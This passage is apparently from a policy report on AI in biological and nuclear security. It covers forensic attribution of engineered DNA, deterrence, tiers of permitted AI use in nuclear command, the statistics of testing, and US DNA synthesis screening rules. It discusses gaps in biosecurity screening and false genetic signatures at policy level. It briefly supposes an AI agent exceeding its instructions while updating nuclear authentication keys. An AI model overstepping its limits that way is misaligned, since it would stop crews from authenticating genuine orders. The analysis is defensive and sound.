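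AI adds another version of the same problem. A government that wants to know whether a biological design tool could produce something dangerous has to try to generate dangerous designs with it. The results might improve its vaccines and detectors, but they would also be a list of candidates for a weapon. A rival who stole the files could not tell whether they were made mainly for defense or for a weapon.

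Koblentz recommends that governments be open about their defensive programmes so that others don't misread them. That would help with most research, but a government can't publish everything. A report on which diseases its detectors miss would reassure its rivals but also help anyone planning an attack.

### Naming the attacker

After an unusual outbreak, investigators have to decide whether it is natural, accidental or deliberate, and then who was responsible. In microbial forensics, scientists compare the organism's genetic sequence with those of known strains, look for signs of engineering, and examine any material found with it. Other investigators interview patients, map the cases and collect intelligence.

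The hardest test of these methods so far was the investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States and infected another 17. That October, ABC News reported that the spores contained an additive associated with Iraq, but later analysis did not find it. The FBI spent years pursuing an American scientist who turned out to be innocent and received a settlement worth millions of dollars.

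Meanwhile, researchers noticed that a few of the bacteria grown from the letters looked different from the rest, and traced the differences to genetic mutations. The FBI tested about a thousand samples from laboratories that held the same strain. Only eight had all four mutations it used as markers, and it traced all eight to one flask at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Bruce Ivins, the scientist in charge of the flask, killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. The FBI concluded that he acted alone and closed the case in 2010.

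That conclusion remains disputed. Other people also had access to the flask. In 2011 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but could not prove it alone. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticised the statistics, partly because the FBI had not established how often the same mutations might arise independently. After years of work, and with the letters themselves to examine, scientists could say where the spores had probably come from, but identifying who had posted them was left to detectives.

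AI could help trace engineered organisms to their makers, who have to choose among many ways of doing the same job and whose habits leave patterns that software can learn. *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes a public competition to match pieces of engineered DNA to the laboratories that made them. The competition used 81,833 plasmids, small loops of DNA that biologists use as routine tools, in 1,314 categories, nearly all of which were single laboratories.

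| | Result in the competition |
|---|---|
| Winning entry's first choice was right | 81.9% |
| Right laboratory was in its first ten choices | 94.9% |
| Shortest list that included the right laboratory 95% of the time | 11 names |
| Shortest list that included it 99% of the time, using the winners' models combined | 177 names |

These results are impressive, and the lists may be more useful than the first choice because investigators can use them to rule out suspects. The models' probability estimates were much less trustworthy, differing from the true success rates by an average of 23.5 percentage points for three of the four winning entries. Crook and colleagues did not penalise such errors in the competition, so better-designed models might avoid them.

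A real attack would be much harder to trace. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) notes that few engineered pathogen genomes are public, and that the laboratories handling the most dangerous organisms are missing from the data used to train these models. A secret weapons laboratory would certainly be missing too. If it worked in similar ways to a university laboratory in the training data, a model might confidently name the university as the source.

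One suggestion is to identify the country instead. In 2020 researchers at MIT correctly predicted plasmids' country of origin more than 75% of the time, across 33 countries. Applying this method to a secret laboratory assumes that it works like the open ones in the same country, which seems plausible if its staff trained in them, but much less so if they trained abroad. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' article also warns that some modifications leave no trace and that an attacker may plant a false signature.

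AI-designed organisms could weaken forensic attribution. If a model makes the design choices that a scientist used to make, the result no longer reflects the scientist's habits. Two laboratories in rival countries using the same downloaded model might produce designs with the same quirks, and forensic software could then identify the model but not its user. Nobody has shown this with a real pathogen, but the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former American officials, warns that AI could design agents that escape existing attribution methods, according to a summary carried by Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

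Even with better software, a government would need an organisation that can act on the results. George (2023), in *Statement for the Record*, told Congress on behalf of the same commission that the United States had neither a plan nor an apparatus for determining how and why biological events begin. A government also has to persuade its allies, who may reject a model's conclusion if they can't see how it was reached, particularly after the American claims about Iraq in 2003. A program called PlasmidHawk partly solves this problem by showing which pieces of DNA led to its answer, and it is nearly as accurate as the best systems.

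### Deterrence by denial

If a victim may never find out who attacked it, a threat to retaliate is a much weaker deterrent. The alternative is deterrence by denial, which means convincing an attacker that the attack will fail.

A simple model shows how the two kinds of deterrence compare. Let *s* be the chance that an attack does serious harm, *G* what the attacker would gain from that harm, *q* the chance that the victim correctly identifies the attacker and retaliates, and *R* the cost of the retaliation to the attacker. Attacking looks worthwhile if

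*s* × *G* > *q* × *R*.

Suppose *R* is ten times *G*. An attacker using missiles can expect *q* to be close to 1, so the attack would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed. If *q* is only 5% for a covert release of disease, the attack looks worthwhile whenever *s* is above 50%. The victim can make it less attractive to a calculating state by doubling its chance of identifying the attacker or, with the same effect, by halving the chance of serious harm. Halving the chance of harm also works against a group that doesn't care about retaliation, and it saves lives if the attack happens anyway.

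Denial is expensive when it depends on a separate vaccine for each disease. Koblentz cites estimates, now more than 20 years old, that a new biodefence vaccine took eight to ten years and $300–400 million to develop, while turning a pathogen into a weapon took two or three years. The first COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year to develop. AI may further shorten the search for vaccine candidates, but trials and manufacturing still take time.

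After producing a vaccine, a state also has to vaccinate people. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States planned to vaccinate soldiers and health workers against smallpox. It vaccinated more than 500,000 military personnel, but fewer than 40,000 of the 440,000 civilians it had aimed for.

Defences that work against many diseases avoid some of these problems. Filtered air in a command centre protects the staff whichever germ is used, and good hospital reporting can reveal an outbreak of any kind. These defences should also worry a rival less, because scientists don't have to make a dangerous germ to develop them. Mass vaccination of troops is more ambiguous, because an attacker would also want to protect its own soldiers before releasing a disease.

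American interest in denial has grown since COVID-19. Parthemore and Weber (2021), in *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons*, proposed it while the failures of the pandemic response were still in the news. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, link deterrence to a country's resilience. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for spending on AI for disease surveillance, medical countermeasures and attribution. DiEuliis and Giordano (2026), in *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence*, consider denial important but not enough by itself. They are probably right, because no country can protect everyone from every disease and an attacker could exploit a single gap.

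### An outbreak during a nuclear crisis

Several nuclear states have said they might answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. India's 2003 doctrine keeps open the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological attack on India "or Indian forces anywhere". Russia's 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use in response to the use of any weapon of mass destruction against Russia or its allies. These threats may deter a biological attack by a state that expects to be caught, but they also mean that a mistake about the origin of an outbreak could start a nuclear war.

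Suppose two nuclear-armed states are in a crisis, and 300 people fall ill at a base that supports one side's mobile missiles. On the fourth day, an AI system reports with 80% confidence that the pathogen came from the other side's laboratories. An adviser might tell the leader that there is an 80% chance the enemy attacked, but that doesn't follow from the system's result without answers to several other questions. The answers below are invented.

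| Question | Chance | Chance that everything so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| Was the outbreak deliberate? | 50% | 50% |
| If so, did the pathogen come from the rival's laboratories? | 60% | 30% |
| If so, did the rival's government order the attack? | 80% | 24% |
| If so, is it about to launch a nuclear strike? | 50% | 12% |

The table uses 60% instead of the system's 80% because of the errors that Crook and colleagues found. Disease also spreads easily in barracks, so an outbreak there may well be natural. The anthrax mailed to Americans in the 2001 letters seems to have come from the US Army, so the source of a microbe may reveal little about who released it.

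In the earlier example of a disarming strike that left ten of 100 launchers, striking first looked better to a leader who put the chance of an enemy attack above 40%. An 80% chance is far above that threshold, and 12% is below it. Although the 12% would add to any fear the crisis had already created, confusing the two figures could still change the leader's decision.

The leader would have reasons to worry beyond the software's report. Koblentz describes how an attacker might use disease against bases and command centres so that the illness peaks as its own forces advance. Sick crews also can't drive launchers out of their garrison, so each day of illness would leave more missiles exposed. The state might respond by giving everyone antibiotics and sending healthy crews into the countryside with their missiles. The rival may have had nothing to do with the outbreak, and could see this response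 as preparation for an attack.

A third party might even want to provoke a war between two other states. In the 1960s, strategists worried about catalytic war, in which a third party attacks one superpower and makes the other look responsible. Koblentz writes that this worry faded in the 1970s, partly because early-warning systems could track missiles back to their source. There is no equivalent system for tracing disease. If officials treated the answer from one piece of software as final, a group that could plant a false genetic signature would only need to make that software give the wrong answer.

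An outbreak leaves more time to respond than a missile alarm does. Doctors can treat the crews, and investigators can check whether people in nearby towns have the same illness. If they do, a natural outbreak is more likely. Investigators can also ask whether the AI system was able to answer "unknown" or had to choose from a list of known laboratories. The leader could even ask the rival for samples from its collections to compare. A guilty government would probably refuse, but so might an innocent one that was hiding defensive research.

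## Nuclear AI: what to forbid, test and fund

Nuclear forces could use AI to choose a missile's target or to predict when its cooling pump will fail, and a state has little reason to treat the two uses alike. A national programme can sort uses by how much harm a wrong output could do and whether a person would have time to catch it. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, describes a workshop whose presenters similarly worried less about outputs that people can check without time pressure than about outputs meant to support a rapid decision.

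| Tier | Uses | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid | Deciding to launch; carrying out a launch without human action; reassigning missiles to new targets during an attack | Nobody can undo a mistake |
| Admit only after testing | Merging warning data; summarising intelligence for leaders; drafting strike plans | A person could catch a mistake, but might have only minutes |
| Encourage | Finding flaws in nuclear command software; predicting equipment failures; monitoring treaties; keeping crisis messages moving | People can check the output, and the gain is more time or fewer breakdowns |

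### Where the lines fall

Few people would argue with the first tier, the uses to forbid. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls automated retaliation "highly risky", and takes the same view of nuclear weapons that steer themselves and pick their own targets. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) proposes to ban AI from launching or detonating nuclear weapons, on the grounds that only the president should make that decision. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, also wants the software that helps with warning to be physically disconnected from the launch systems. Physical separation is a better safeguard than an instruction because a software fault can't cross the gap.

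Experts disagree about how risky it is to use AI in nuclear planning. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work on strategic stability for the US Joint Staff, considers it relatively safe in an essay published with the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Machine learning already does the first sorting of the satellite images used for American targeting, and he thinks it may help prevent errors like the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Participants in the 2025 workshop rated planning and targeting as higher-risk uses. Kimball would keep AI out of the selection of nuclear targets altogether.

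They are partly talking about different tasks. Analysts who sort images for a plan that may go unused for years can check the software's work, so this use needs fairly ordinary testing. Staff who ask a model to draft a new strike during a crisis mostly can't, which puts that use at the limit of what a state should allow. Long himself counts letting AI redesign an attack as it happens among the riskier uses, for example by finding a replacement for a missile that failed at launch. He notes that this could let a state manage with fewer weapons, but the software would be choosing targets faster than anyone could review them.

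The role of software also tends to expand. Long describes how this could happen with the binder of reference material that an American president would use in a nuclear decision. Staff might first put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases, then let the software suggest information the president seems to want, and finally let it recommend a response. Each change looks small, but the result is an AI adviser that nobody decided to create. The Federation's 2026 report therefore recommends "firebreaks", which require a new review, tests and authorisation before a tool is used for a more sensitive function.

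### Uses worth paying for

The best candidates add time or reliability without telling anyone whether to launch.

**Cyber defence.** AI can search nuclear command software for flaws before an enemy finds them. Engineers can run the search on a copy, so a mistake only wastes some effort. Scharre and Depp (2026) report that this work is continuing, although they think the Pentagon has given nuclear operations lower priority than intelligence, planning and office work in its use of AI. The head of Strategic Command sounded more enthusiastic when he told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission.

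**Maintenance.** *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists predictive maintenance among the uses of AI that could make nuclear forces safer and more efficient. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary inspection, and the normal inspection schedule can still catch a fault the model missed. Long thinks AI could also help prevent handling errors like those of 2007, when an American bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country.

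**Treaty monitoring.** Software can pick out the few satellite images that show a change at a missile base for analysts to examine. The same software could help an attacker find launchers. But counting launchers for a treaty requires a reliable picture only every few weeks, while attacking them requires one every few minutes, so a state can fund monitoring without building a system fast enough for targeting.

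AI could support crisis communication by rerouting messages around damaged links, so that orders still get through and leaders can still talk. The Federation mentions CATALINK, a proposed emergency link between the leaders of nuclear states that would keep working when other networks failed.

Long also gives AI agents some jobs in this tier, including routine updates to software and cryptographic keys. These jobs need more caution than the others. Participants in the Federation's 2026 discussions noted that AI models can be very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others.

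An unexpected error does little harm in software that can only suggest which images an analyst should look at, but it can do great harm in an agent with permission to change systems. If the agent exceeded its instructions while updating authentication keys, crews might be unable to authenticate a genuine order. An agent could safely propose the update and leave a technician to make it.

### What American rules already require

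Several American rules bear on nuclear AI, but none of them covers all three tiers.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2025, section 1638 | AI "should not" compromise the principle that people carry out a president's nuclear decisions | Tests, penalties, and what AI may do before the decision |
| Defence act for 2026 | A standard way to assess the Pentagon's AI models, and a committee on advanced AI | Anything specific to nuclear systems |
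| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | No AI in the "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Targeting, and whether it becomes law |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and senior review | Software that isn't part of a weapon |
| Nuclear surety rules | Positive measures to prevent accidental or unauthorised arming, launch or detonation | Whether the advice behind an authorised launch was sound |

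The act for 2025 covers the execution of a decision, but only as a statement of policy. The Senate draft is a real prohibition, but it covers only the decision itself. A complete ban would combine the two, applying the legal force of the Senate draft to both the decision and its execution.

The Senate draft may never take effect. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The full House passed its bill by only 216 to 212 (ExchangeMonitor, *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*, 2026). In the Senate, a procedural vote to take up the bill failed 50 to 46 in July (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Congress had still not agreed on a final text in mid-November (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*,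 2026).

The draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It would require one review before the Pentagon starts developing a system and another before the system enters service. But it exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". A lawyer could argue that this lets missile-warning software skip both reviews, though such software may do more to start a nuclear war than most weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) avoids the problem by listing any use related to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) as "high-consequence". It classifies software by what it does, which is the better model for a national programme.

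Directive 3000.09 is also changing. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told senators in May that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. President Trump ordered a rewrite in June. A state can't rely on its suppliers to set the limits either. In January the Pentagon told its staff to require that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Under that policy, a company's own ban on nuclear uses may not survive contract negotiations, so the limits have to be in the law.

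#### Was there really no guidance?

Taken literally, the Federation's 2025 report was wrong to claim that "there is no existing government guidance to manage or constrain" future use of AI in NC3. The 2022 nuclear policy review had promised to keep a human in the loop, and the surety rules applied to nuclear weapons whether or not they contained AI. President Biden had also signed the defence act for 2025 two months before the workshop. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls section 1638 of that act the first American policy on AI in nuclear command.

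Encode lobbied for section 1638 and has a reason to promote it. An official deciding in 2025 whether to buy a particular warning model would have found nothing in the section about acceptable error rates or who should do the testing. Elsewhere in the same report, the Federation makes a narrower claim that was much closer to the truth, that the United States had no agreed guidance or metrics for assessing possible uses. The 2026 act has since filled part of that gap by requiring a standard assessment framework for the Pentagon's AI models, as LawAI explains, but a general framework may still be too lenient for nuclear warning.

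#### Russia's position

Russia used to say less in public about human control than the other large nuclear powers. In May 2026, it told the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" and that its top leaders exercise strict oversight. In its report to the same conference, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions. Kimball quotes both statements.

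The American promise names two functions, so outsiders can hold the government to something specific. They can also read the American acts and find the gaps in them. The Russian statement would fit almost any arrangement that includes a person, even Perimeter, the semi-automatic retaliation system with an official in a bunker. Both statements declare policy, but neither sets a test that software must pass.

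### Why testing can't certify very rare failures

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean record rules out, at 95% confidence, any *p* for which that chance is below 5%. The limit is where

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
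|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

Testing works well for finding common faults. A system that fails on average once in 100 trials has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials in a row. Finding very rare failures takes an impractical number of trials, and the real position is worse than the table shows for three reasons.

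Trials are often not independent. Developers could make 100,000 test cases by altering 200 recorded missile launches. If the model gets either all versions of a recording right or all of them wrong, the developers have run only 200 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 1.5%, not 0.003%.

Each update restarts the count, because the new version may fail where the old one didn't. The Coons–Reed bill would make each approval last three years and extend it to any "substantially similar variant". Extending approval this way may be reasonable for a missile with a new bracket, but it is much less reasonable for language models, since two models from the same company and generation have given quite different advice about nuclear strikes.

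The formula also assumes that the test cases resemble what the system will encounter in use, and an enemy will look for cases that the tests didn't cover. Shanahan adds that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient.

Engineers can reach lower failure rates by combining systems. If 3,000 trials without a failure show that each of two systems fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both will fail together less than once in a million uses. Confirming that figure directly would take three million joint trials, so for failures this rare a state has to rely mainly on design rather than longer testing, using different sensors, code and training data to keep the failures independent.

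### The Federation's risk framework

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a process with roughly these steps:

1. Strategic Command, the agency that maintains the warheads, the research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices write common guidance.
2. Evaluators measure how often a model presents false content as fact, using data like those it would handle in service.
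3. They watch operators use it in realistic conditions, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure.
4. A team of testers attacks the model and its operators with known methods, such as corrupted training data.
5. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and Strategic Command put the framework into practice. That office and DARPA also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements for the nuclear forces.

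The third step is the most valuable, because an accurate model can still lead to bad decisions if tired officers stop checking it. The proposal is weaker on who can reject a system. Strategic Command would help write and run the tests, then use whatever passed. It knows the work best, but it also wants the tools. The framework sets no pass mark, so a determined sponsor could complete every assessment and buy the system whatever the results. A national programme should give a separate office the power to reject a system.

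It should also start one step earlier, by asking, as the Federation recommended in 2025, whether a change of doctrine, a reorganisation or a simpler upgrade would bring the same benefit with less risk. For a tool meant to give leaders more time, the answer will sometimes be yes.

### Fail-safe reviews that look for AI

A fail-safe review examines the whole nuclear system, not just one tool as a risk assessment does. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as intended, that human judgement is central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology, but AI weakens all three assumptions.

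A new review would start with an inventory of the AI that could influence a nuclear decision. AI may influence one through intelligence reports or cyber defence without being part of NC3, so reviewers would have to work backwards from the president's briefing and identify the software that handled each item. Next, they would introduce an error at each of those points and see how far it travelled before somebody stopped it. Finally, they would ask what happens if crews have to switch the AI off. Reviewers would need to repeat this every few years, and sooner after a major update, because the inventory would go out of date quickly.

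### A warning channel without the model

An independent warning channel would send satellite and radar data to the officers' screens without going through the AI. The existing rule-based software would keep running alongside the new model.

The state then has to decide what to do when the two channels disagree. Suppose each channel detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of days, and their errors are independent.

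| Rule | Attacks missed | Days with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either channel raises an alarm | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Act only if both do | 2% | 0.0001% |

The first rule suits the duty officer, who loses little by checking an extra false alarm every year or two. The second suits the decision to tell the president that an attack is under way. A state can use both rules, so that the model can prompt someone to look but can't trigger a nuclear conference alone. The real figures would be worse than these, because both channels would share some sensors. For the same reason, the model's agreement with the old software should never count as a second source of warning.

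### A protected minimum time to decide

The state would set a minimum decision time, for example seven minutes between the end of the briefing and any request for a launch order, so that faster software does not just produce faster decisions. Contracts would require that every minute saved in processing be added to the leader's time to decide, and exercises would measure whether it was. The rule would bind the staff and the software, which could not present an earlier deadline, but an American president could still decide sooner.

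Blair's timeline of a Russian missile attack shows how high the floor could go. Deliberation starts at about minute 10, the last silo-based missile leaves ten minutes after the president's choice, and the first warheads land at minutes 27 to 30. With a floor of *F* minutes, the missiles get away in time only if

10 + *F* + 10 ≤ 27 to 30, so *F* can be at most 7 to 10 minutes.

If AI saved the full three minutes available in processing, *F* could rise to between 10 and 13 minutes. A floor of 15 minutes or more would mean relying on submarines instead of launching the silo missiles before impact. Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from prompt retaliation in any case. That would give a president hours to decide, more than any warning software can provide.

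The Federation's 2026 report gives another reason to protect the time leaders have to decide. One participant in its discussions argued that delay can calm a crisis by giving diplomats a chance to work through human channels. A minimum decision time would do little against a missile from a nearby submarine, which may leave no time to protect.

### Cost, secrecy and lost advantage

Testing and duplicate channels are expensive. The Senate draft gives much of the testing to the Pentagon's office of operational testing, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds, according to Liang. But 1% of the $154 billion projected for NC3 over ten years would provide $1.5 billion for tests. Participants in the 2025 workshop noted that much of the American system is too old to run AI, so designers can still plan for separate channels instead of adding them later. Cost is a stronger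 objection for a poorer nuclear state, which might do better to buy fewer AI tools than to test many of them badly.

Secrecy is a more awkward problem, because evaluators need to see real warning data and a published list of a model's failures would help an enemy deceive it. A government can give outside experts security clearances and let them work on isolated computers. It can also publish the rules and keep the results secret, but the public and rival states would then have to take the results on trust, which rivals have little reason to do.

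Military officials also worry that a rival who skips the tests will get better tools sooner. Michael cited what adversaries could do as one reason to update the autonomy directive. The worry is justified in cyber defence, where every month of delay leaves flaws open, and it is a good reason to keep that work in the tier with the lightest rules. It is much less convincing for warning and advice, where faster processing could save an American president about three minutes at most and an untested model might add false alarms. If a rival installs an unreliable warning system, the danger of war rises, and installing another in response would not reduce it.

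### One tool from proposal to retirement

Suppose a contractor offers a model that merges satellite and radar data into a single picture of possible missile attacks.

Because the model informs warning but does not launch weapons, officials put it in the middle tier. They first ask whether something simpler would be enough, such as showing both sets of data side by side. They go ahead only if the model can do more, such as following faint tracks that the existing software loses.

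**Laboratory tests.** Evaluators collect 300 separate events in which satellites detected something harmless that looked like a missile, and pair each with normal radar data to test whether the satellite error makes the model misread the radar too. In the earlier warning example, a double alarm was more likely false than real once radar repeated about 1% of the satellites' errors. If the model misreads the radar in none of 300 independent events, the evaluators can be 95% confident that its rate of repeated errors is below 1%, which only just meets that threshold.

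In tests with crews, officers would work full shifts with the AI model while evaluators planted occasional mistakes in its output. Some crews would also see the direct sensor data. If crews without that data accepted far more of the planted mistakes, a direct display of the data would become a condition of approval. Another team would try to fool the model with jamming and corrupted data.

In a shadow run, the model processes live data for two years, but only the evaluators see its output. Long expects AI to pose a modest risk of false alarms compared with the present semi-automated system. The trial can test this because both systems process the same events. Even if the model raises no false alarm in 730 days, its true rate could be as high as 0.4% a day, or about three every two years. The trial can therefore show that the model is no worse than the existing software on common errors, but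 not that it is safe enough to trust alone.

**Limited service.** The separate testing office therefore approves the model only to draw a duty officer's attention to something. The model has no connection to launch systems, and its output doesn't count as confirmation by a second sensor. If Strategic Command later wants the model to brief the president, the process starts again.

**Monitoring and removal.** Crews report errors and near misses to an incident register. The Senate draft and the House bill described in MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* would both set up some form of this register. Each new version of the model goes back to the laboratory. Fail-safe reviewers can order the model's removal, but this is practical only if officers can still do the work without it. Crews would therefore need regular shifts with the model switched off.

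## Biological AI: what to forbid, control and fund

A government that owns nuclear weapons can decide how much AI to build into them, but members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) may not own biological weapons, so they have no lawful biological arsenal to regulate. In biology, a national programme has to govern the state's defensive research, the civilian AI tools that a weapons effort could use, and the companies that supply DNA and laboratory equipment.

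The outright ban is the easy part, because existing law already covers weapons designed with AI. The BWC obliges each member to prevent anyone on its territory from making biological weapons, and in 1990 the US Congress made producing them a federal crime. A state could usefully add two orders to its own defence laboratories and contractors. The first would forbid them to use AI to design an agent or a delivery device for hostile use. The second would require them to get permission before using AI to design a dangerous agent for defensive study. The second order would matter more in practice, because laboratories are unlikely to describe their own work as hostile.

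Controls on suppliers and tools do less against a capable state than against a small group, since a state can own DNA synthesisers, pathogen collections and computers. The controls can still hinder a state that has to buy some of these abroad, and the records they create could help investigators after an attack.

### Screening DNA orders

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces synthesis screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. DNA suppliers then began checking orders voluntarily. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes the process from inside one of these companies. The supplier checks each order for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other risks. If it finds one, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use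 before deciding whether to make the DNA.

This costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. A supplier that skips the checks may win that customer, which is why Gammack wants the government to make them compulsory. He has a commercial interest, because a universal rule would remove the advantage of competitors who don't screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture (an industry shaping the rules to suit itself) among the risks. But Gammack's account of the incentives is convincing, and a voluntary system can fail in this way without anyone being malicious.

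On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must:

- screen every order above a minimum length, using software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency;
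- verify its customers;
- report concerns about an order that it cannot resolve;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The screening software will also send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A benchtop machine must run only jobs that verified software has authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and run mock attacks on the software and the suppliers to see what they miss.

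The government enforces the policy through its research funding. A researcher who violates it can lose current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

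The main advance in the new US rules on synthetic DNA is that someone other than the supplier will check compliance. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("The US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"), a summary of a report in *Science*, slightly overstates the change by presenting it as the moment when voluntary practice became a requirement. The previous policy, set out in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, already made buying from suppliers who followed set practices a condition of federal funding. However, suppliers vouched for their own compliance, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

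#### Buyers outside the policy

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from any supplier. They may be a minority of the market. In 2024 the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby said federally funded bodies made up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA, according to a podcast transcript on Podchaser. A supplier that serves both kinds of customer may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to privately funded buyers has little reason to pay for screening.

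Older benchtop machines are another gap, because the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back but does not require it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that scientists can also alter DNA in many ways without ordering it.

Most proposals to cover private buyers would make the seller responsible for screening. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in January 2026, that would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers. The bill would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027.

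Mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, alongside American DNA manufacturers. The AI companies give up little by signing, because the letter asks for limits on a product they don't sell.

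#### Britain and the European Union

Britain published voluntary guidance on screening in October 2024. The European Commission instead included screening in its proposed biotechnology law, as ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, notes.

| | Who has to comply | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, guidance of 2024 | Nobody | Voluntary |
| United States, policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal research money | Condition of funding |
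| United States, Senate bill | Suppliers | Binding if passed |
| European Commission proposal | Suppliers | Binding if passed |

The European design would cover more customers, since it applies regardless of who funds them. The American policy is already in place, though a later president could withdraw it. A state that wants both speed and coverage can attach conditions to its grants first and legislate afterwards.

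No country can screen orders placed entirely outside its borders. Hopkins thinks American rules could still spread, because foreign suppliers will have to meet them to sell to American customers. For those suppliers, this seems more promising than waiting for a treaty, but it does not affect a state-owned supplier serving its own government.

#### Keeping screening effective

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit funder. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to the suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9). That would be a large improvement, but it shows why Sentinel Bio doesn't consider screening enough by itself.

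It also recommends that public documents not reveal which suppliers might let a bad actor's order through. This makes outside scrutiny harder, since legislators and foreign governments would like to see the test results. NIST could publish the standard and the overall pass rate while keeping the details of each failure confidential.

AI-redesigned sequences can be hard for screening software to detect, though companies shipped fixes before researchers published that finding in October 2025. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* concludes that somebody has to pay for updates, check that they work and make sure suppliers install them.

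The American government has not yet shown that it will pay for NIST's new duties, which are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University worries that NIST must do a great deal of work quickly without knowing whether the money will come. The policy came out 15 months late. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported in early October that suppliers would have to start judging sequences by what they do instead of by what they resemble in 11 days, and that the promised federal guidance had not appeared. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects a huge amount of extra work for the biosafety officers who oversee university laboratories.

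### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

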